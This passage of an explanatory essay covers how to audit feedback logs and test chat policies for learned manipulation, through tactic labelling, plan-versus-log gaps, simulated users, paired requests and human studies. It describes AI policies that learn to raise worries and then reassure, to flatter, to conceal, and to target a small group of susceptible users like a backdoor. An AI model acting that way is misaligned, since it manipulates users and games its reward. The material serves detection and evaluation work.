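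In the invented log, such a record would show why 400 calm users heard a worry and the other 9,600 did not. It would therefore also show whether the 400 users' average of 5 minutes holds for calm users in general. It would not show why 1,000 people arrived worried.

### Labelling tactics

The auditor then labels tactics such as guilt, false urgency, flattery and concealment. To develop their definitions, Sharma and colleagues first had a language model summarise rated conversations and grouped the summaries to see what kinds of problem came up. Another model then generated borderline examples for a researcher to rate, until it classified the boundaries between "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe" as clear enough.

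Labelers can usually recognize guilt, urgency and flattery from the wording, but to recognize concealment they have to know what the system left out, such as a failed booking or a cheaper option. That information may still not be enough, as the judge model used by Williams and colleagues missed many cases even when its input included the failed booking.

The reward comparison should cover only similar situations. In the invented log, calm users' sessions average 5 minutes whether or not the response raises a worry. Across all users, sessions with a raised worry average 5 minutes and the others average 6.3, because the others include people who arrived worried and stayed 20 minutes. Comparing all sessions would therefore make the tactic appear to shorten sessions. The Claude feedback study made a similar within-group comparison when it checked thumbs ratings within each subject area.

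### When most flags are false

Suppose a service has one million conversations and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are manipulative. A classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity catches 900 of these. If its specificity is 99 per cent, it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is 9,990. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then

$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

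One person would need about nine working weeks to read the flagged conversations at two minutes each. Reducing false flags would improve precision far more than catching every manipulative conversation, which would raise it only to 9 per cent.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

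False flags also make a tactic look less effective than it is. Suppose manipulative conversations last 20 minutes and harmless ones 5. If only 8 per cent of flagged conversations are manipulative, flagged conversations average 6.2 minutes and the rest about 5.0, so the difference appears to be 1.2 minutes instead of 15. To correct for this, an auditor can read a random sample of 300 flagged conversations. About 24 would be manipulative, and dividing the 1.2 minutes by that share gives roughly 15. This correction assumes that wrongly flagged conversations are as long as other harmless ones, which may not hold if the classifier tends to flag emotional conversations and these run long.

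Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers in sequence. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, which left 110,233 of about 1.5 million for a larger model to rate. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the small model discarded 11.7 per cent of those in which the larger one found moderate or severe potential for distortion. The larger model gave the same rating as a human labeller in 74 per cent of 350 cases and was within one level in 96 per cent. These cases came from only 50 conversations, all in English, with severe ones deliberately over-represented, so they can't show how often the model wrongly flags ordinary conversations.

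The main results put an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Even if every severe rating for distorting someone's picture of reality were wrong, the rate for that label would be only about 0.076 per cent. At that rate, a classifier that caught 90 per cent of the manipulative conversations in the example above would have a precision of just over half.

### What a clean sample proves

If an auditor reads $n$ randomly chosen conversations and finds no manipulation, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate $p$ is at most about $3/n$. At that rate, the chance of finding no manipulation in the sample, $(1-p)^n$, is about 5 per cent. If the auditor finds none in 3,000 conversations from a log of one million, the log could still contain up to about 1,000 manipulative conversations, as many as in the example above. Lowering that limit to 100 requires reading 30,000 conversations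 and finding none. If readers miss one case in ten, the limit on the rate rises to about $3.3/n$.

How low the limit needs to be depends on the algorithm. With the earlier penalty of $60/\sqrt{n}$ minutes, where $n$ was the number of examples, 83 examples of raising a worry were enough for the algorithm to choose that tactic. To show that a log of 11,000 sessions contains fewer than 83 examples of a given tactic, an auditor would have to read about 400 sessions and find none. The rule covers only tactics that the auditor would recognise.

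### Finding out what the feedback rewards

Labeling a log finds only the tactics that somebody thought to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds patterns without a prepared list. It uses pairs of answers to the same message, with a record of which one a person preferred. The method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference. The network has 32 features and uses about four for each pair. A language model then reads examples with high values of a feature and describes what they have in common. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

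Across seven datasets, these features averaged 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of the preferences they revealed would concern an auditor.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
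| Community Alignment | Presents things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |

On LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, the strongest examples were pairs in which one answer properly refused a harmful request and the other often complied. People overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded preference in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would score 25), and its other scores did not change significantly. This small correction produced a large gain, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

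The method finds correlations. In the Community Alignment data, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A model trained on this data could still learn to avoid the topic where it is relevant. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to capture whether the answer is correct. For the same reason, the method would probably miss concealment and fluent lies. It also needs two answers to the same message, but deployed chat services usually record only one.

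*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) instead compresses preference data into a short list of written principles, which may reveal biases in the people who gave the feedback. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. Their method also found the LMArena preference against refusals, which the written principles missed.

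### Tactics that work on a few people

An average over all users can hide a tactic that works well on a few. Suppose flattery shortens sessions by 0.2 minutes for 98 per cent of users and lengthens them by 8 minutes for the other 2 per cent. The tactic looks useless because it shortens the average session by about 0.04 minutes. A policy that can recognise the 2 per cent would still gain 8 minutes from each of them. Models in experiments by Williams and colleagues singled out gameable users in a similar way.

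Movva and colleagues measure such differences by letting each person $a$ have their own taste $\beta_a$ for a feature:

$$\Pr(\text{preferred}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma \ell\big), \qquad \beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

Here $z$ measures how much more strongly the feature appears in one answer than in the other, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. $\beta$ is the average taste for the feature, and $\tau$ measures how much people's tastes differ. People in the Community Alignment data disagreed most about layout. They generally preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but the model estimates that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. An auditor would look for a tactic with an average effect near zero and a large $\tau$. This requires many ratings from each person and a way to link each person's ratings.

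Small groups also leave little data. In the log of one million conversations, a group that accounts for 2 per cent has 20,000, of which only 20 would be manipulative at the same rate. If session lengths have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, an average over 20 sessions has a standard error of 2.2 minutes, so only differences above about 4 minutes would be distinguishable from chance. Testing ten tactics in 20 groups means 200 comparisons, and about ten would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The auditor should check any striking result on conversations left out of the search.

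A service can use the conversations themselves to group users. Sharma and colleagues rated how vulnerable the user seemed in each conversation and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Potential for distortion was more common where users seemed more vulnerable. These labels should stay out of the training data, because a label such as "dependent" would make it easy for the policy to target those users.

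### Counting the examples of each step

The auditor counts the log entries for each action in each situation and compares each count with the minimum needed to overcome the algorithm's pessimism. The log has 400 examples of raising a worry, well above the 83 needed, and 900 of reassurance, so pessimism will not block either step. The auditor should then repeat the count with a separate label for users whom the system made worried. The log has no examples of reassuring these users.

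In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues show how few cases a recommendation can rest on. They used 20,090 intensive care admissions to rebuild a published system that had learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis. In one situation, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen for only six patients. All six survived, while 13 of the 161 patients who got the usual treatment died.

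Six survivals out of six are compatible with a true death rate of up to 39 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent under the usual treatment. Other recommendations were also based on few examples. In the 100 situations where doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment, the log contained an average of 6.4 examples of it, compared with 154.5 of the most common treatment. A policy trained on people's reactions could likewise come to rely on an unusual tactic if it seemed to work on the few users who encountered it.

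### Comparing the plan with the log

The invented log passes most of these checks. Raising a worry looks neutral because it earns no more reward than a plain answer. Reassurance earns far more than a referral, but it looks kind, so an auditor has no obvious reason to label it a tactic. The two never occur in sequence, so an auditor who read all 11,000 sessions would find no example of the sequence to label.

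To find it, the auditor has to do the same calculation as the algorithm. They compute Q-values from the log without pessimism, using the description of situations that the policy will use. For each starting situation $s$, they then subtract the best average that any recorded action has achieved:

$$\text{gap}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \max_a \bar{R}(s,a)$$

Here $\bar{R}(s,a)$ is the average total reward of the recorded sessions that began in $s$ with action $a$.

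| Starting situation | Planned minutes | Best recorded average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Worried | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The auditor sorts the situations by gap and follows the plan from the ones at the top of the list. The auditor then writes out each sequence of actions and counts the sessions that contain it. For calm users, the sequence is to raise a worry and then reassure at length, and no session contains it.

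Subtracting the best average instead of the overall average makes the result easier to interpret. Sessions that began with a worried user averaged 18.6 minutes, and the expected length under the plan is 20 minutes. The extra 1.4 minutes come from choosing a recorded response more often, which the comparison of tactics already covers. The 7 minutes for calm users come only from combining sessions.

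This check follows from how Q-learning works, but no one seems to have published a test of whether it finds manipulation in human logs. The closest test is the sepsis study, in which Ji and colleagues took the starting situation of each recorded hospital stay and simulated five stays under the learned policy. They subtracted the recorded reward from the simulated one and read the cases with large differences alongside the medical notes. In one case, the patient had died of respiratory failure, to which lung cancer likely contributed. The patient survived in all five simulated stays, two of which ended within four hours, even though fluids and vasopressors do not cure lung cancer.

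They traced the sudden endings to a fault in how the original researchers had prepared the data. The researchers had cut off any stay longer than 20 four-hour steps and recorded it as if it had ended there, so the model learned that even a very ill patient might be discharged at any moment. Of the simulated stays that ended in survival, 52.8 per cent ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9 per cent of those in the training data. Splitting long conversations in a chat log into fixed blocks could cause a similar fault.

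The study shows that reading the largest gaps can find serious errors in a published system. It also shows that a large gap can come from badly prepared data or missing information about the patient, rather than a clever strategy. In a chat log, a gap can also come from a helpful strategy, such as Levine's example of a support system that calms an angry customer before starting a long repair. Somebody therefore has to read the sequences and ask whether users would object if they understood what the system was doing.

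A gap of zero does not show that the log is safe to train on. Suppose the old system had reassured the 200 users it made worried, and they had stayed 20 minutes. Raising a worry would then average 12 minutes in the log and the gap would disappear, but the comparison of tactics would still show 12 minutes against 5. A hidden cause can also remove the gap. In the earlier example where the old system raised worries only with users about to leave, the estimate for the tactic was 3.8 minutes, so the plan would be to give a plain answer.

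Lucky results can also shrink the gap. If the log contained the 20 unusual replies from the earlier example, each tried once, the best result would average about 8.7 minutes and cut the gap for calm users from 7 to 3.3. The auditor can avoid this by ignoring actions with few examples when calculating the best recorded average. The auditor can detect strategies that take several visits only by joining each user's sessions.

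Real conversations are also too varied for a table of situations. Ji and colleagues used a published design that sorts patients' conditions into 750 groups, and an auditor could group summaries of conversations similarly. If the groups are too broad, the calculation joins sessions that have little in common. If they are too narrow, it joins almost none, but a neural network trained on the same log may still generalise across the groups. Trying several group sizes would help, but nobody knows which size would match how a large language model generalises.

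### Tracing a plan back to its entries

When the auditor finds a suspicious plan, other tools can help to show which entries it came from. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much the estimated value of a policy changes when one entry is removed:

$$I_j = \hat{v}_{-j} - \hat{v}$$

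Recalculating the estimate once for every entry would take far too long, but some simple kinds of value estimate have exact shortcuts. Experts then review the entries that most influence the estimate and judge whether they are typical or errors.

Removing any single entry from the invented log changes the 12-minute estimate by at most 0.02 minutes, because hundreds of ordinary sessions support each step. By this measure, the estimate looks reliable.

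Gottesman and colleagues' test for dead ends is more useful here. An entry is a dead end if it leads to a situation where the log has nothing similar to the policy's next action. With separate labels for the two kinds of worry, all 200 entries in which a calm user became worried are dead ends, because the next step in the plan is reassurance and none of these users got it. Gottesman and colleagues apply the test to influential entries, so an auditor must extend it to every entry along the plan.

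Removing whole groups of sessions shows more than removing single entries. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) sort recorded sequences into clusters of similar behaviour and train a new policy without each cluster in turn. A cluster helps to explain a decision if leaving it out changes that decision. If several clusters change the decision equally, the method selects the one whose removal alters the data least.

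That rule could leave out half of a stitched strategy. Without the 400 sessions in which the system raised a worry, the policy would answer calm users plainly. Without the 900 sessions of long reassurance, the estimate for raising a worry would fall from 12 minutes to 5, the same as for a plain answer. The strategy needs both groups, but the method would identify only one. An auditor should therefore list every cluster whose removal changes the decision or substantially lowers its estimated value.

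The method requires training one extra policy per cluster. Deshmukh and colleagues trained 8 to 10 extra policies in each of three simulated environments, with between 60 and 1,000 recorded sequences. This takes almost no compute for a small table of situations, but retraining a large chat model ten times would take a great deal. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the results and confirmed the claims only in part, with the best support in a simple grid world. They call the method's effect questionable because it does not yet generalise to many environments.

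In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) trace decisions to short segments of behaviour, because a long sequence can contain several behaviours. This should work better for stitched strategies, since each session contributes only part of the strategy. Unaided judgment is a poor substitute for such tools. When Deshmukh and colleagues asked people to explain an agent's choices in a simple navigation task, the participants named the wrong influences 30 per cent of the time on average.

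After any repair, the auditor should compare the plan with the log again. Deleting the 400 sessions with a raised worry closes the gap for calm users and keeps the reassurance of worried ones. Deleting the 900 sessions of reassurance also closes the gap but would remove help that people who arrived worried may need. Filtering with a judge model needs the same check, since Williams and colleagues found that training on conversations their judge had approved could still produce a harmful model.

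### Auditing without reading private conversations

Several of these checks require someone to read private conversations. Sharma and colleagues avoided this in their main sample. Classifiers rated each conversation, and a language model described the relevant behaviour. Another step grouped these descriptions and summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. The researchers found that the summaries did not always reflect the conversations accurately.

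Privacy rules also limited them to one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether a user followed the advice, came back the next day or became dependent. An audit under the same rules could not measure how an individual responds over several visits, or find a strategy of gaining a user's trust in one session to exploit it in another. A service could ask a sample of users for permission to link and read their conversations, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

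Readers comparing the plan with the log may not need real conversations at first. The auditor could give a language model only the planned sequence of actions and have it write an invented dialogue that follows them, so that readers could judge the tactic without seeing anyone's messages. But the dialogue might be gentler or harsher than the policy would be, so a reader's approval of it would not establish that the policy's use of the tactic is acceptable.

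## Test the trained policy before and after release

Once a policy exists, engineers can give it any situation and see what it does. It is harder to find out how its actions would affect people, but the log can help. Engineers can reweight the logged sessions to estimate the new policy's reward, or use them to train a model of how people react and then run the policy against that model.

### Reweighting old sessions

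Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from sessions that another policy recorded. A basic version uses the same ratios as YouTube's recommender, but multiplies them over every step of a session and applies the result to the session's total reward $R_i$:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $b$ the logging policy.

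The estimate from the invented chat log is again only 2 minutes for the policy that worries every calm user and then reassures them, because no session contains the full sequence. This gap is visible in the weights, which should average about 1 but here average 0.5, because half of what the policy would do is missing from the log.

Even if the estimated number of minutes is correct, the engineer cannot tell from it how the policy achieved that score. A policy that worries people and one that gives slightly longer plain answers could both score 5.5.

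The same weights can be used to estimate any other outcome in the log. In the invented log, 2 per cent of calm users became worried. Reweighting by the first action alone gives an estimate of 50 per cent under the new policy, which is a much clearer warning than the estimate of minutes. But this works only for recorded outcomes, and few logs contain anything like regret.

### Predicting how preferences would move

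*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict, before release, how a recommender would change its users' tastes. The paper's log contains the lists of items that users saw and the item each user picked.

The researchers train a network to use a person's history to estimate what they will want next. The log does not contain preferences, so the researchers assume a formula for how people choose, in which people are more likely to pick items that better match their preferences. Training adjusts the network until its estimated preferences, put through this formula, predict the recorded choices.

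The trained network can then simulate a user under a new policy. The policy proposes a list, the network predicts the user's preferences and choice, and the choice becomes part of the history for the next round. Repeating this for many users shows how the policy would change their preferences.

To judge the result, the researchers compare it with "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust. One option is no change from the initial preferences. Another is whatever change would occur under a recommender that picks items at random. The distance from a safe shift is

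$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the new policy, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what the user wants by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what the user would have wanted under the safe shift. Each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences. If ten items are worth 0.9 each to the user as they have become, but would have been worth 0.2 each to the user as they were, the distance is 7.

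Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. These users adapted their tastes to what they expected to see. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more reward by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences it induced | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender |
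|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised for leaving the safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scored highest under the preferences it had created, but the same items had slightly negative value under users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty reduced value under current preferences by about 30 per cent and removed most of the preference shift. The one-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, though only about half as much, so a short horizon does not necessarily prevent it.

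The researchers trained and scored the recommenders for these results with full knowledge of how users change, then repeated the test with only the learned network. A penalised recommender trained on users simulated by the network did nearly as well, with a true score of 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones. For the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table, the network estimated the distance from initial preferences at 4.3 instead of the true 7.6, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly. An engineer could therefore use such a model to choose between policies, but should not rely on it to measure the size of the shift.

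More can go wrong with real users. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing preferences, but that incentive may not exist everywhere. The formula for how people choose may also be wrong, although in their test a moderately wrong formula did little damage and could be detected because it predicted choices less accurately.

A new policy can also put users in situations that no earlier policy produced. A model trained on the invented log would predict that users stay 20 minutes for reassurance after the system worries them, even if they would actually stay 7. Testing the policy against that model would repeat the mistake that made the policy look good in training.

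The choice of safe shift is also open to dispute. A recommender that introduces somebody to jazz moves them away from their initial preferences, and so does one that draws them into conspiracy theories. A random recommender is not neutral either, because its effect depends on the catalogue, and it moved tastes in the simulation too. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes apply to harmless policies. A large distance from the chosen safe shifts is a reason to examine a policy, but only the users could say whether they would object to the change.

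### Language models that play the user

For chat policies, engineers often have a language model play the user so they can run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to harm. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns, used a simulated user for this reason. Such conversations can show which tactics a policy uses, but they are less reliable for predicting whether a tactic would work on a person.

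In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

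*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in the benchmark Zhou and colleagues used also cannot give up on the goal. Testing the invented chat service with such a user would not show what the service loses by driving calm people away.

Simulated users can also be harder to influence than real people in some situations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed a user's opinion, and compared the user's next message with simulated ones.

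| Who replied | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (about 200 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed an opinion that Luna was supposed to hold but that another model judged to be wrong, Luna objected 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real users. A test with this simulator would therefore make flattering people's mistakes look like a poor way to win approval, although real users seldom object to it. The other simulators distinguished between challenges and endorsements more as people do, but they objected too often to both.

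A test for manipulation that uses simulated people must estimate effects accurately, and realistic answers don't guarantee that. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models predicted people's answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of how much each message changed those answers were off by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the error of the regressions. Showing the models answers from similar participants made the simulated answers more accurate but made most of the effect estimates worse.

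Such errors occur partly because a simulated user can turn into a different person during the test. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may start simulating him as a serious athlete. In the invented service, a model given a worrying reply might start simulating a user who had been anxious all along. The simulator would then recreate the confounding in the log, because anxious users are the ones who stay 20 minutes.

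Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this with questions whose answers the conversation can't change. If 30 per cent of simulated users say they have children after talking to one version of a system and 50 per cent after talking to another, the test is comparing different people. Specifying facts about the user that were relevant to the situation in advance reduced the problem, but irrelevant facts sometimes made it worse.

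Training a simulator on a service's own log can introduce another error. A common method labels each recorded conversation by how it turned out, such as "the user ended up frustrated", and trains the simulator to act out the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails with a new policy. In its example, one product sells 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded users bought something. A new agent that always recommends the better product would sell 80 per cent of the time, but the simulated users would still buy only half the time.

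A harmful effect can disappear in the same way. In the invented log, 2 per cent of calm users became worried, so a simulator with such labels would keep producing 2 per cent even for a policy that actually worries half of them. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing simulated users only by what was true before the conversation, or updating their state after each turn from what has happened so far.

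A small experiment with people can correct some of these errors. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026), raw model outputs recovered only 39 per cent of the effect that the media site Upworthy had measured in experiments on people. Calibrating the outputs against human results closed the gap. For a chat policy, the human results would have to include reactions to the new policy's tactics, since a correction based on ordinary replies might not apply to them.

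### The same request from two users

Williams and colleagues' model learned to target the 2 per cent of users who were gameable. They compare such targeting to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers, although no attacker had planted this one.

A tester can look for manipulation by sending the policy the same request twice and changing only one fact about the user, such as how much they depend on the chatbot. Someone who doesn't know which version produced which reply then rates both. If the policy behaves harmfully in 10 per cent of the versions where the user depends heavily on the chatbot, 29 pairs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harmful behaviour at least once.

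A difference between the replies is not always bad, because a dependent user may need a more careful answer. The tester should also run the same pairs on the model from before training. A difference that appears only in the trained model probably comes from the training.

Choosing which fact to change is hard. Williams and colleagues' models could target people by their favourite colour, which few testers would think to vary. A tester could instead add the same request to the end of many real user histories, with permission, and check what the users who got unusual replies have in common. Some of the conversations should also run for several turns, because a policy can identify susceptible users from their responses.

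### Studies with people

In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained models offline on ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from various chatbots in 2023. Two years after the ratings, they invited 530 of the same people to talk to the models without telling them which was which. People preferred the trained models to the original one, but the trained models were also more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

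The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. It ranked the models in roughly the same order as people did, but it predicted individual judgments poorly and talked about different subjects than the participants did. A company using only simulated users would have learned which model people liked best, but not much about who liked it or why. The researchers did not measure whether the traits people rewarded changed their beliefs or choices.

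Akbulut and colleagues measured such changes. Their participants stated an opinion or preference, then either read information cards or talked to a model with a hidden goal. All the material favoured one side. The table shows how many participants who started on the other side switched.

| Subject | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
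| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Telling the model to use manipulative tactics significantly affected switching only in the health task. In the finance task, people could risk a small real bonus on their chosen strategy, and 60 to 62 per cent did so after talking to a model, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so a company should test in the countries where it will release the policy.

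In the public policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent from the other model. Both models changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and disparaging another group was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting.

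With simulated participants, the rates of manipulative replies rose to 64.5 and 22.3 per cent. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They also note that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would see its messages, so the participants' behaviour may not explain the whole increase.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek advice from GPT-4o on everyday subjects such as loneliness or investing. In most conditions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful. Scores from existing detectors of manipulative language had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved.

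Language models that read the whole conversation did better at predicting the change, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model was still off by 14 points on a 100-point scale, which is only slightly better than always predicting no change, since beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average. For now, testers have to ask people to find out how far a conversation moved them.

In both studies, the researchers gave the model its hidden aim in writing. A company could use the same design to test a policy trained on a log, but compare the policy with the model it started from and give neither any instructions to persuade. Participants would need a full explanation afterwards, which is also a good time to ask whether they object to what the policy did.

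### How many users a live test needs

Some effects will appear only with real users. In a live test, the service randomly assigns people to the old or the new policy. For an outcome that either happens or does not, a cautious rule for the number of users in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{4}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the groups. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

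Suppose a manipulative tactic raises approval from 40 to 80 per cent among 2 per cent of users and has no effect on anyone else. Average approval then rises by only 0.8 percentage points.

| Who is compared | Difference | People needed per group | Users to screen per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.8 points | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| Only the susceptible users | 40 points | 25 | 1,250 |
| Users with a label that is right one time in four | 10 points | 400 | 5,000 |

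The last row is for a label that flags every susceptible user, plus three other users for each of them. Even this crude label makes the test more than ten times smaller. Labeling also reduces the number of susceptible people exposed to the tactic, which would fall from about 1,250 in a test on all users to 25 in a test with a perfect label.

The service has to assign the labels before the test, using information that the policy cannot have changed. If it checks 20 groups and adjusts for the higher chance of a false alarm, each group needs roughly twice as many people. Sample size also limits paid studies. With 500 people in each arm, a study can reliably detect a difference of about 9 percentage points. But if only 2 per cent of people are susceptible, each arm would include about ten of them, so the researchers would have to recruit such people deliberately.

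### What to record besides the reward

In this example, the test detects a rise in approval, and a service that looked only at approval would call the result a success. The service therefore also needs to measure outcomes that the policy was not trained to raise, and it should choose them before the test starts.

A week after a conversation, a service could ask people whether they regret anything they did because of it. It could also check whether they now believe something false, and whether they spent more time than they had said beforehand they wanted to. For a sample of conversations, it could explain what the policy did and ask whether they object. Their answers would be the closest available measure of manipulation as defined here. The question about regret will miss people who never discover the harm, so the factual questions and the explanation matter most when a tactic depends on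 concealment.

These questions should go to everyone in the test, including those who stopped using the service, because a survey of active users only would miss many of the people with the most reason to complain.

After release, the service can keep a small random group on the old policy for some months. This group is a more realistic baseline than a random recommender, because it shows how people's preferences change without the new policy. To compare preferences, the service should occasionally offer both groups the same choices, since people who see different things will choose differently even if their tastes are the same. If the service retrains the policy on new logs, it should leave the old policy unchanged. Otherwise both groups could drift in the same direction, and the comparison would show no difference.
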